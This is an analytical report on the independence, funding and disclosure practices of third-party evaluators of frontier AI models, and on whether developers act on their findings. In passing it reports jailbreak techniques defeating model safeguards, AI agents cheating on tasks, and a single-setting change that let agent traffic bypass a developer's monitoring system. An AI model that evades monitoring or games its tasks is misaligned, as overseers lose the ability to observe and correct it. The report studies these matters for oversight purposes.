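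An evaluator can also refuse to give a verdict. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo did so with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much from the results without a lot more work. A certifier interested only in fees would have found it easier to issue a pass.

SecureBio has published more detail about models it could test without permission. In April 2025, it and several partners released a test of practical virology, along with exact scores for named models. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own areas of expertise. *Coarse Grades* predicts this kind of detail when the grader doesn't need the seller's cooperation.

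These specialists are less separate from the developers than their legal forms suggest. Bak-Coleman (2026) complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One example is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy, then worked for a philanthropic funder and now runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust "Cleaner Futures", an imaginary evaluator of oil companies with similar ties to BP and Shell.

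The comparison is a fair test of public trust, and the favourable ratings that Moody's gave to its shareholders' investments show that ownership can matter. It is weaker as evidence of bias, because Bak-Coleman documents connections but does not show that anyone softened an evaluation. The size of the connection also matters, since a donor with most of her wealth in one developer has a much stronger interest in its evaluations than one who owns a little of it through a fund.

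### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for the test itself. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, released FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. At the time, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

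OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark and owned them, and it had access to most of the problems and solutions. Its contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. The arrangement became controversial in January 2025, after a contributor described it on the forum LessWrong.

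Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI's score was genuine but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

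Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April and published a score of about 10%, less than half the figure its client, OpenAI, had advertised. The gap has several innocent explanations. OpenAI had let the model use more computing power, the two tests used different sets of problems, and the o3 that OpenAI released was not the one it had tested in December.

Epoch also changed its terms, disclosing who owned the problems and setting aside 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. For Tier 4, a later and harder set, OpenAI had 28 problems with their solutions and Epoch kept another 20 to itself. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it owned, its models should have done better on those. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 that it didn't.

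OpenAI's money therefore seems to have bought an early copy of the test and silence about the funding, rather than a false score. The silence mattered because readers can discount a result if they know that the developer paid for the test and has the answers, as the more careful investors do in Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings. For the first weeks after the benchmark's release, readers had no reason to discount the result. An announced set of hidden problems is a better remedy than a promise, because anyone who trusts Epoch can compare a model's score on those problems with its score on the rest.

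### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began as a university research project and charged no fee to list models on its leaderboard. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Developers could enter unreleased models under code names and see how each performed before choosing which to launch.

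*The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 paper by researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from the site's contests, while 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%. Cohere makes models that compete on the leaderboard, so some of the researchers had an interest in the result.

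This is very close to ratings shopping. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical models and each receives 3,000 votes. Chance alone would typically put each rating off by about 6 points, and the highest of the 27 would on average be about 13 points too high. That can move a model up several places where the leading models are close together. The researchers tried this on a small scale by entering the same Cohere model twice, and the two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052.

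Their simulations suggested a much larger effect, around 100 points from trying ten variants. The Arena's operators replied that this confused luck with quality. Variants differ, they argued, so a developer that picks the best one may be launching a better model. They compared the complaint to calling it unfair that the best shooter in professional basketball scores above the league average. They said that any developer could test as many models as it liked, and that further votes after release would correct a lucky rating.

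The reply is right about luck, but it assumes that the public gets the model that earned the rating, which wasn't true of Llama 4. Meta advertised the second-place ranking of an experimental version it had tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked 32nd once the Arena tested it. More votes on the experimental version would have made its rating more precise, but wouldn't have shown how good the downloadable version was.

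After the Llama 4 episode, the Arena published the disputed contests, said that Meta should have been clearer, and tightened its policies. It rejected the researchers' proposal to publish the scores of every private variant, arguing that scores for models nobody can use would not help anyone. But readers could learn from those scores how many variants a developer tested to get a good result. Publishing only the number of variants would be nearly as useful and would reveal nothing about an unreleased product.

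Fees do not explain any of this, because the Arena's financial ties to developers came afterwards. The project became a company, raised $100 million in May 2025, and began selling evaluations to developers that September. Farhi and colleagues attributed hidden rejections to sellers' ability to choose whether to submit to a certifier, and the same choice matters here. The Arena needed developers to enter their best models, and it attracted them with private testing.

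### Government institutes in Britain and the United States

Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of the science and technology department and has had a budget of around £66 million a year. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for its much smaller American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, within the government's standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

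Neither government gave its institute the legal power to demand access to an unreleased model. Both institutes have relied on voluntary agreements with developers. The American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The institutes therefore depend on developers for access, as METR does.

At first, the government institutes published detailed results. In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) released a technical report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes separately tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards. US AISI found that, in most cases, publicly known tricks got past the built-in safeguards it tested. The report came out four weeks after Anthropic released the model, too late to inform decisions about adopting it on the first day. A similar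 report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

Other publications have been less specific about individual models. In May 2024 the British institute reported results for five models that it identified only by colours, and its review of AI trends in December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models, mostly without identifying the model behind each result. Readers could learn that safeguards were weak in general, but not which developers' models to avoid. In April 2026, however, the institute published an evaluation that named the model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts.

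The American centre said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It has published full reports on only a small fraction of these. Developers mention some of the others in their system cards, usually briefly. Developers also share information privately with government evaluators. Anthropic, for example, said in 2025 that the two institutes would receive a minimally redacted version of its report on Claude 4's capabilities.

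The centre's September 2025 report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek is an example of what it publishes when it doesn't need permission. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the centre was free to name them, compare them with American ones and give exact figures. When tested with a common technique for evading safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

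Permission is only one possible reason for the contrast. The American government also wants its own companies to beat China's, and the commerce secretary used the report to warn against relying on foreign AI. METR has no trade policy to promote, but its evaluations show a similar pattern. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations from 2025 as having no company involvement, and all three covered Chinese models. METR could easily test those models without asking their developers, whereas the most thorough tests of a closed American model require its developer's help.

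### Whether public money brought fuller disclosure

Governments paid for some detailed reports on named models, but such reports did not become routine. A plausible cause is that developers grant access voluntarily, but governments also have their own reasons not to publish. For example, a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may rely on classified knowledge.

Secrecy of that kind justifies withholding methods and some results, but it is a poor reason to withhold the number of tests begun or the names of released models the institute has examined. If an institute doesn't publish those, the more likely explanations are a promise to the developer, ordinary official caution or a wish to avoid diplomatic trouble.

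Governments also have business with developers. In February 2025, the British government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services, on the same day that it gave its institute its present name. An institute's staff may never feel any pressure from such a deal, but a minister who hopes for investment from a developer shares some interests with a consultancy that sells the developer's product.

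| Case | Payer | Who selects the evaluator | Who controls publication | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture may publish, subject to redaction; reporting standards unsettled | Joint business selling Claude |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors | Anthropic, if METR agrees | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Free tokens, equipment and office space |
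| Specialists at OpenAI | OpenAI, unless they decline | OpenAI | OpenAI reviews drafts; many results appear in its system cards | Work for rival developers |
| FrontierMath | OpenAI | OpenAI | Epoch, though its contract delayed disclosure of the funding | OpenAI owns most of the problems |
| Chatbot Arena, early 2025 | Grants and donations | Developers choose to enter | Developers could keep private variants' scores hidden | Sold evaluations to developers later |
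| British institute, unreleased models | Taxpayers | The institute, if the developer agrees | The institute, within agreed terms | Government deals with developers |
| American centre, unreleased models | Taxpayers | The centre, if the developer agrees | The centre, within agreed terms | Government buys and promotes American AI |
| American centre, DeepSeek | Taxpayers | The centre | The centre | Rivalry with China |

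The eight cases do not separate the effect of who paid from the effect of how the evaluator got access, because the two vary together. In every case where the developer paid, it also chose the evaluator and agreed to the work. Taxpayers paid for the only case in the table that did not need the developer's consent. If a report on DeepSeek is blunter than a paragraph in an OpenAI system card, the reason could be who paid or whether the evaluator needed the developer's consent.

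Comparing reports by the same evaluator is more informative, because its source of funding stays roughly the same. The American centre, SecureBio and METR have published detailed results on models they could test without permission, but the centre and METR have withheld important material when they relied on a developer for access. This suggests that needing a developer's permission limits what evaluators disclose, whoever pays them. The comparison is still imperfect, because models that can be tested without permission are already public and there is less about them to keep secret.

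Accenture and METR could provide the opposite comparison, between evaluators with similar access but different payers, much like the one between Moody's and S&P. They would have to examine the same Anthropic model, answer some of the same questions and publish their first conclusions before seeing each other's. One pair of reports would prove little, since a consultancy and a research nonprofit also differ in skill and outlook, but a series could show whether the paid evaluator was consistently more lenient.

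## Grades, thresholds and certificates now used for AI

Most people who rely on an AI evaluation see only a summary of the result, such as a letter grade, a certificate or a statement that a model is below some limit. In the theory of coarse grades, an evaluator may gain from withholding detail because more developers then agree to be evaluated. That reason cannot apply when a developer reports on itself, as Anthropic did in August 2026.

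### Not yet a factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' abilities improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Automation, rather than extra computing power, must also be a plausible cause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic calls the threshold "a potential early warning". Anthropic fears a process in which AI keeps improving AI and produces at least a thousandfold gain within a year.

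Anthropic wrote in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it still found a figure above two plausible. METR read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July.

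Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, but readers could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A reader who thought every factor between 1 and 2 equally likely would have a best guess of 1.5, which means that a year's progress now takes eight months. At the estimated factor of 1.97, it takes six months and about three days, which is almost two months less than she would guess and only about three days more than at the threshold of 2.

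The error grows if she wants to know how much faster the researchers are working. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time, so in a simple model of Cotra's, making software improve x times as fast requires them to work roughly x² times as fast. If the factor measures software improvements, a guess of 1.5 implies that researchers work 2.25 times as fast, while 1.97 implies almost 4 times. Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress, because software is only one source of that progress.

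The answer "not yet" also omits how likely it was that the factor had already passed two. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2, with errors equally likely in either direction, there is a 44% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance, but an early warning is supposed to come before anyone is certain. If a missed warning does five times as much harm as a false alarm, Anthropic should issue the warning whenever the chance is above one in six.

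Trade secrets don't explain the wording well, because rivals would have learned hardly anything more from "roughly two" than from "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic may simply have answered the yes-or-no question in its own policy. It also had something to gain from staying below the threshold, because it had planned to finish several demanding projects by the time its models reached it. Mowshowitz's list of these projects includes comprehensive logs of AI development and ambitious research on security.

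The polluting factories in Gujarat also had a reason to stay below a limit. Researchers noticed something wrong there partly because auditors reported numbers that clustered just under the limit. If a developer reports only "below" year after year, outsiders can't see whether its results cluster in the same way. Outsiders know about the 1.97 because Anthropic gave METR the private version and did not redact the figure from METR's review.

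Detail can also be lost before anyone writes a report. In its May review, METR recommended that Anthropic's survey of its own staff use a larger sample and finer answer options. It also objected that Anthropic's argument about full automation overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up well before that point.

### A threshold that is hard to measure

By November METR had better data, but whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold still depended on the method of measurement. In its main analysis, METR used a composite of many benchmark scores and estimated that the recent rate of improvement was about 1.9 times the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other developers' models gave 1.4. Most of the METR team settled on a ratio of about two after considering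 other evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted.

The measured increase also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase.

The two sides could even agree on every number and still disagree about the threshold. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the policy counts all of the acceleration and requires only that AI be a plausible cause, a doubled pace crosses the threshold. If it counts only AI's own contribution, the relevant factor is

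1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8,

which falls short. In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's public report the same week and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

The verdicts "not yet", "imminently" and "already" sound further apart than they are, because most of the disagreement concerned how to measure and what to count. A reader who saw only the verdicts would think that something dramatic had happened between August and November, or that somebody was badly wrong. Reporting an estimate of about two, with a wide margin of error, would avoid that impression.

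### Letter grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a donor-funded nonprofit that campaigns against a race to build superhuman AI, grades companies whether or not they agree to it. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and companies' answers to a survey. The institute published failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

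Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01. The index uses the American scale, on which a B− is worth 2.7 and a C+ is worth 2.3, so Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04 and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. Both would have moved up a step if the institute had rounded to the nearest grade. OpenAI got the same grade as Google DeepMind, although its score was much closer to a C+ than to Google DeepMind's score.

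Readers can correct for this because the scores are public. The averaging is a more serious problem. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, which concerns the danger that advanced AI poses to humanity as a whole, and no company scored higher than D+ in that category. In an overall grade, good disclosure can make up for a weak plan to keep control of very powerful AI. Harbaugh and Rasmusen warned about this problem in cases where a single flaw should be enough to fail a product.

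The institute's donors and campaigns give it some reason to grade harshly. Its grades also describe companies' practices, so a buyer can't use them to choose between two models from the same company.

### AILuminate's five grades

AILuminate is a safety test for chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. Members' dues help pay for the test, and some members make models that it grades. MLCommons sends a chatbot many prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm, then uses other AI models to judge which replies break its rules. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* uses five grades, from Poor to Excellent, to rate a chatbot overall and on each hazard.

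Developers can submit their systems to MLCommons, which can also test publicly downloadable models without their help. It publishes bad results as well as good ones. Its first grades, released in December 2024, included a Poor for OLMo, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI.

Most MLCommons grades compare a chatbot with a reference based on two openly available models. A chatbot is graded Good if it breaks the rules 0.5 to 1.5 times as often as the reference. If the reference breaks them in 4% of its replies, Good covers rates from 2% to 6%, so one Good chatbot may give three times as many bad replies as another. Very Good covers 0.1% to 2%, a twentyfold range. A business with ten million conversations a year could therefore get anywhere from 10,000 to 200,000 bad replies from a Very Good chatbot. A chatbot could also get a lower grade without changing if MLCommons later chose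 a safer reference.

The grades describe how models behave in ordinary use. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several frontier models had grades of Good or Very Good, but every model tested did worse when the prompts included attempts to bypass its safeguards. MLCommons has a separate test for such attempts, which is still in draft.

### A certificate linked to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that offers insurance for AI agents and maintains a standard for them called AIUC-1. The standard covers matters such as security, privacy and reliability, and AIUC revises it every quarter. A business applies and pays to be certified against the standard. An outside auditor checks its procedures, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced in early 2026 that its certificate had helped it obtain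 insurance for its agents.

AIUC-1 mostly concerns products built on frontier models, such as customer service agents, so outsiders learn little from it about the risks inside a frontier developer. The public can see that an agent has passed, but can't distinguish a business that failed or gave up from one that never applied, because neither has a certificate.

The link to insurance should make AIUC more careful about whom it certifies, since a lenient pass can lead to expensive claims, but only to the extent that AIUC shares in the losses. If it earned a commission on each policy while another insurer paid the claims, it would gain from passing more applicants until that insurer objected.

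### Exact rates from Gray Swan

Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security services, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The company pays for the tests itself and doesn't need developers to volunteer, because it can buy access to their released models like any other customer. For each model, the tracker gives the exact share of runs in which an AI agent cheats on its task.

Suppose five models cheat in 1%, 4%, 8%, 50% and 60% of runs. A pass mark of 10% would put the first three in the same class, even though one of them cheats eight times as often as another, and it wouldn't show how badly the last two did. Even an exact rate is an average across scenarios. A model that cheats in 4% of runs might cheat every time in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others, or it might cheat occasionally in all of them. In the first case, but not the second, a customer could avoid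 the cheating by not using the model for one kind of task.

Evaluators that publish exact figures can still have conflicts of interest. Gray Swan has worked for developers it now ranks, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Such ties could influence how it designs or scores its tests. But if Gray Swan released its scenarios, outsiders could rerun them to check a precise rate, which would be easier than checking an expert's C+.

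### Whether voluntary schemes give less detail

| Format | Who pays | Does it need consent? | Are bad results public? | Public detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Donors | No; the survey is optional | Yes | Letters, overall scores and grades in six areas |
| AILuminate | Consortium members, including developers | Not for models anyone can download | Yes | Five grades, overall and for each hazard |
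| AIUC-1 | The applicant | Yes | No | A pass |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Gray Swan | No | Yes | Exact rates |

The four formats fit the prediction that certifiers give less detail when they need the seller's consent. AIUC-1, the only one that depends entirely on applicants, is also the coarsest and the only one that does not reveal failures. But four cases are very few, and AIUC-1 differs from the others in ways that could also explain its format. Its certificate covers many kinds of agent, whose error rates would be hard to compare, and its main readers are corporate buyers who want to know whether they may sign a contract.

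The Safety Index shows that an evaluator may choose coarse grades for reasons other than attracting companies, since the institute grades companies whether or not they ask. It probably uses letter grades because newspapers and the public understand them immediately, and because expert opinions aren't precise enough to make the difference between 2.28 and 2.30 meaningful.

AIUC could provide a better test by letting certified businesses publish their exact results, much as in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's honors scheme. If strong applicants wanted to publish and AIUC refused, the need for applicants' consent would explain the refusal only if allowing publication would have led weaker applicants to drop out.

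Unsolicited schemes have a different weakness, which is that they can examine only what is public. Gray Swan can test released models and the Future of Life Institute can read what companies publish, but neither could have found the 1.97 figure, which was in a private document and partly concerned models that Anthropic had not released. The public therefore gets its most exact results about what is easiest to examine from outside.

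### Published evidence or usable verdicts

Cotra argued in September 2026 that the AI industry cannot develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on evaluators' opaque judgment. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too vague to verify, so Cotra wants evaluators to spend less effort checking them and more producing evidence. Cotra also wants evaluators to publish enough of that evidence for readers to reach their own conclusions.

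Cotra expects this to expose lenient evaluators and to help in two other ways. Companies could learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them on their own models. They rarely share such details privately, for legal and social reasons, and attempts to arrange such sharing have proved difficult. Scientists outside the companies could also help set standards. A loss of control would harm them as much as anyone, but they gain much less than employees from rapid progress, so they would probably accept more delay for safety.

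The factor-of-two dispute supports her view. A useful threshold needs an agreed baseline and measure of progress, and a rule for how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI. Outsiders could begin to argue about these only after METR published its estimates and their ranges.

But the same dispute shows a problem with the first benefit Cotra describes. Evidence that lets a rival copy a safety method may also let it copy a faster way to train models, and Anthropic gave this kind of risk as its reason for the November redactions. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to work around trade secrets. Her argument is therefore stronger for evidence about monitoring or past accidents than for evidence about the speed of research, because the most informative facts about research speed are often the ones a competitor most wants.

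Many readers also need someone to reach a conclusion for them. Anthropic's August report was 186 pages long, and Mowshowitz, who reads such documents regularly, found it hard to get through. A hospital that wants to buy an AI assistant will not read a report like that from every supplier. It can require a certificate in its contract, which is much easier to enforce than a requirement that the evidence be reassuring. A court has to decide whether a company took reasonable care, and it cannot give a range such as "between 1.1 and 2.9" as its answer. If evaluators refuse to give verdicts, buyers and judges will have to reach their own, usually with less expertise.

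This case for verdicts is strongest where people agree on what to measure. Testers can check whether a customer service agent reveals other customers' addresses, and most buyers would agree that it shouldn't. There is no comparable agreement about how much faster AI research can become before it is dangerous. A certificate based on an arbitrary limit would give developers a target to stop at, as Energy Star did for refrigerator makers, with little reason to think the target was safe.

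Insurers have good reason to demand detailed test results rather than rely on a verdict, even when the public sees only a pass. Suppose the chance that a certified agent causes a $1 million loss in a year ranges from 1% to 5%, with an average of 3%. An insurer that sees only the certificate has to charge everyone at least $30,000. The maker of the safest agent expects losses of only $10,000, so it may go without insurance. As in the used-car problem, its exit raises the average risk among those still insured, and so their premiums. An insurer that sees the test results can avoid this by charging each business according to its risk.

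## Counts of published findings and of what developers did about them

A strict verdict or a detailed report makes AI safer only if somebody acts on it. In November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study that counts how often developers visibly act on evaluations. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

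### From 1,120 findings to 25 responses

The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers kept the 211 that were adverse and empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. The British institute's results for five models identified only by colours would presumably be excluded, however alarming they were, because nobody could hold a particular developer accountable for them.

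Of the 211 findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each of these, they looked for a specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it described a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

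Governments did little more. The researchers documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Judging findings by developers' own frameworks makes it harder for a developer to dismiss them as irrelevant. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) points out that these frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, so deciding what counts as a hazard under them takes judgment. Deciding whether a response is proportionate also takes judgment. Still, errors would have to be very common to change the conclusion that most significant findings lack a proportionate response. If the researchers had wrongly rejected 30 responses, 69% of the significant findings would still lack one.

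Some developers also had little chance to respond. A finding from August 2026 was less than four months old when the study appeared, and a developer can't add a safeguard to copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### Fixes that developers did not announce

The 86% measures missing public responses, and developers probably fixed some of these problems without saying so. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of flaw a company might fix quietly, because it has little to gain from publicising the flaw afterwards. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely.

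If developers privately fixed a fraction f of the 154 problems, and every public response was a real fix, the share they acted on is

(25 + 154f) ÷ 179.

If developers quietly fixed half of the 154, they acted on 57% of the significant findings. To have acted on a majority, they must have quietly fixed at least 65 of the 154.

The requirement of attribution has a similar effect, because a developer that announces a new safeguard without mentioning the evaluator counts as not having responded. The developer may have left out the credit to avoid admitting that it released a flawed model. Or it may have planned the safeguard anyway, in which case the researchers were right not to count it. The definition can also be too generous, because a developer can announce a measure that doesn't work.

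A private fix protects users as well as a public one does. But customers can't tell a developer that quietly fixed a problem from one that ignored it, so they can't favor the developer that fixed it.

### What a bad report costs a developer

The economic models differ on who should pay a certifier, but they generally assume that a bad report costs the seller something. Suppose fixing a flaw before an evaluation would cost a developer $5 million. A strict evaluator would find and publish the flaw 90% of the time, and a lenient one 30%.

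| Cost of a published report | Expected loss, strict evaluator | Expected loss, lenient evaluator | Who gets the flaw fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $1.8 million | $0.6 million | Neither |
| $10 million | $9 million | $3 million | Only the strict evaluator |
| $20 million | $18 million | $6 million | Both |

The evaluator's strictness matters only if a published report costs the developer between about $5.6 million and $16.7 million. If it costs less, changing who pays for the evaluation to get a stricter evaluator would not make the developer fix the flaw. The Belfer Center figures suggest that many findings cost developers less than about $5.6 million, but they don't prove it, because a developer might lose customers over a report and still decide that a fix would cost more.

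Companies' reports to investors also suggest that bad news about AI often costs them little. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved disclosed to investors in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Even with risks sorted into only seven broad kinds, 42% of incidents had no match in the filings. When any mention of harm from AI counted as a match, 26% still had none. Either the companies did not expect such incidents to cost investors much, or they failed to warn investors about them. The method covers only companies that file with the commission, so it reveals little about developers that were still private.

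If bad reports did developers no harm, however, developers would have no reason to influence them, just as a seller who doesn't mind failing has no reason to buy a false pass from a certifier. Yet Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought control over what evaluators could publish. They may have wanted only to protect trade secrets. Or most findings may do a developer little harm while a few would do it great harm, and developers may bargain for control because of those few. Published findings would then be disproportionately the ones a developer can safely ignore.

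### Developers' own reports compared with outside ones

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were the developers' own. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and developers funded some of these evaluators. A small set of charities, companies and governments provided most of the money behind the evaluations. Two evaluators that depend on the same donor are less of a check on each other than they appear to be.

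Developers' reports also contain less detail than outside studies, at least on social harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Each source received a score on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of the gap comes from sampling, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for work on these topics but included developers' reports whether or not they covered any of them.

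The change over time is more informative. Models released in the third quarter of 2022 scored an average of 2.25 for reporting on environmental costs, and those released three years later averaged 0.18. The mix of companies differed between the two periods, but Reuel and colleagues also found that individual companies reported less than before. In Dye's model, a silent seller may have no evidence to disclose, but a company that once published its emissions evidently knows how to measure them, so readers have reason to treat its silence as bad news. The unravelling argument therefore implies that the company should keep publishing. One developer's representative told the researchers that companies report nothing because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". That strategy works if readers don't notice the omission, as in the disclosure experiments, or don't care about emissions when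 they choose a model.

Some omissions from developers' reports are hard to attribute to caution. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described their tests for chemical and biological dangers in three reports from spring 2025. Each report included useful details that the other two left out. If one developer can safely publish a detail about its methods, its rivals can probably publish similar details about theirs.

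Chinese developers publish much less. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

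Published results are rarely repeated independently. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected about 102,000 of them, covering 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark. For 98.2% of these combinations, only one party had reported a result. In Gujarat, by contrast, engineers repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings. For 180 combinations, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic information needed to reproduce a result, and the developers supplied none. Both records are poor, though some of the gaps may reflect how the data were collected.

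### Which outside evaluations are independent

These counts treat anyone outside the developer as a third party. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, set a higher standard. They ask whether an evaluator can choose what to test without a provider's approval, publish without restriction, keep working as new models come out, and attack a model without risking the loss of access to it. They also distinguish authority over a test's design from control of the resources it needs, including computing power, data, funding and access to the model.

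They applied this framework to 12 African evaluation projects and to three joint exercises by an international network of government institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control these resources never achieved more than partial independence. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and Britain, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any models.

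Adan and colleagues count a charitable grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. They count free credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. This distinction supports treating METR's donations differently from its free tokens. The study covers only the 12 projects with enough public documentation to examine, so they are not a representative sample.

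### Why published findings cannot show what is missing

Even a perfect count of published findings would not show how much evaluators and developers had withheld. Suppose evaluators publish 300 reports, of which 60 describe a serious problem. If they began only 300 evaluations, they found a serious problem in 20% of them. But the same 300 reports would appear if evaluators began 400 evaluations and developers silently withdrew from the other 100 after reading drafts that described a serious problem. Evaluators would then have found a serious problem in 160 of 400 evaluations, or 40%.

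Unpublished findings could also make the true response rate higher or lower. Suppose evaluators made another 100 significant findings that never became public. If developers fixed all of those but none of the 154 that drew no public response, they acted on 125 of 279, or 45%. If they fixed none of either group, they acted on 25 of 279, or 9%. A developer might fix a hidden problem because it was serious enough to hide, or ignore it because nobody else knew.

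The 211 hazardous findings among 1,120 can't be read as a rate of danger, because selection affects which evaluations are run and which results are published. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who decide case by case whether to host an evaluation may be more willing when they expect a favourable result. Other evaluations never start because nobody with the necessary skill has access. Selection can also make models look worse than they are, since an academic who finds no flaw may not write up the result.

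The Belfer Center total also combines several types of evaluator. Splitting it by who paid the evaluator would help, but the separate counts could still mislead. If developers drove away strict evaluators and kept lenient ones, the strict ones might have published few findings because they had little access.

### A register of engagements

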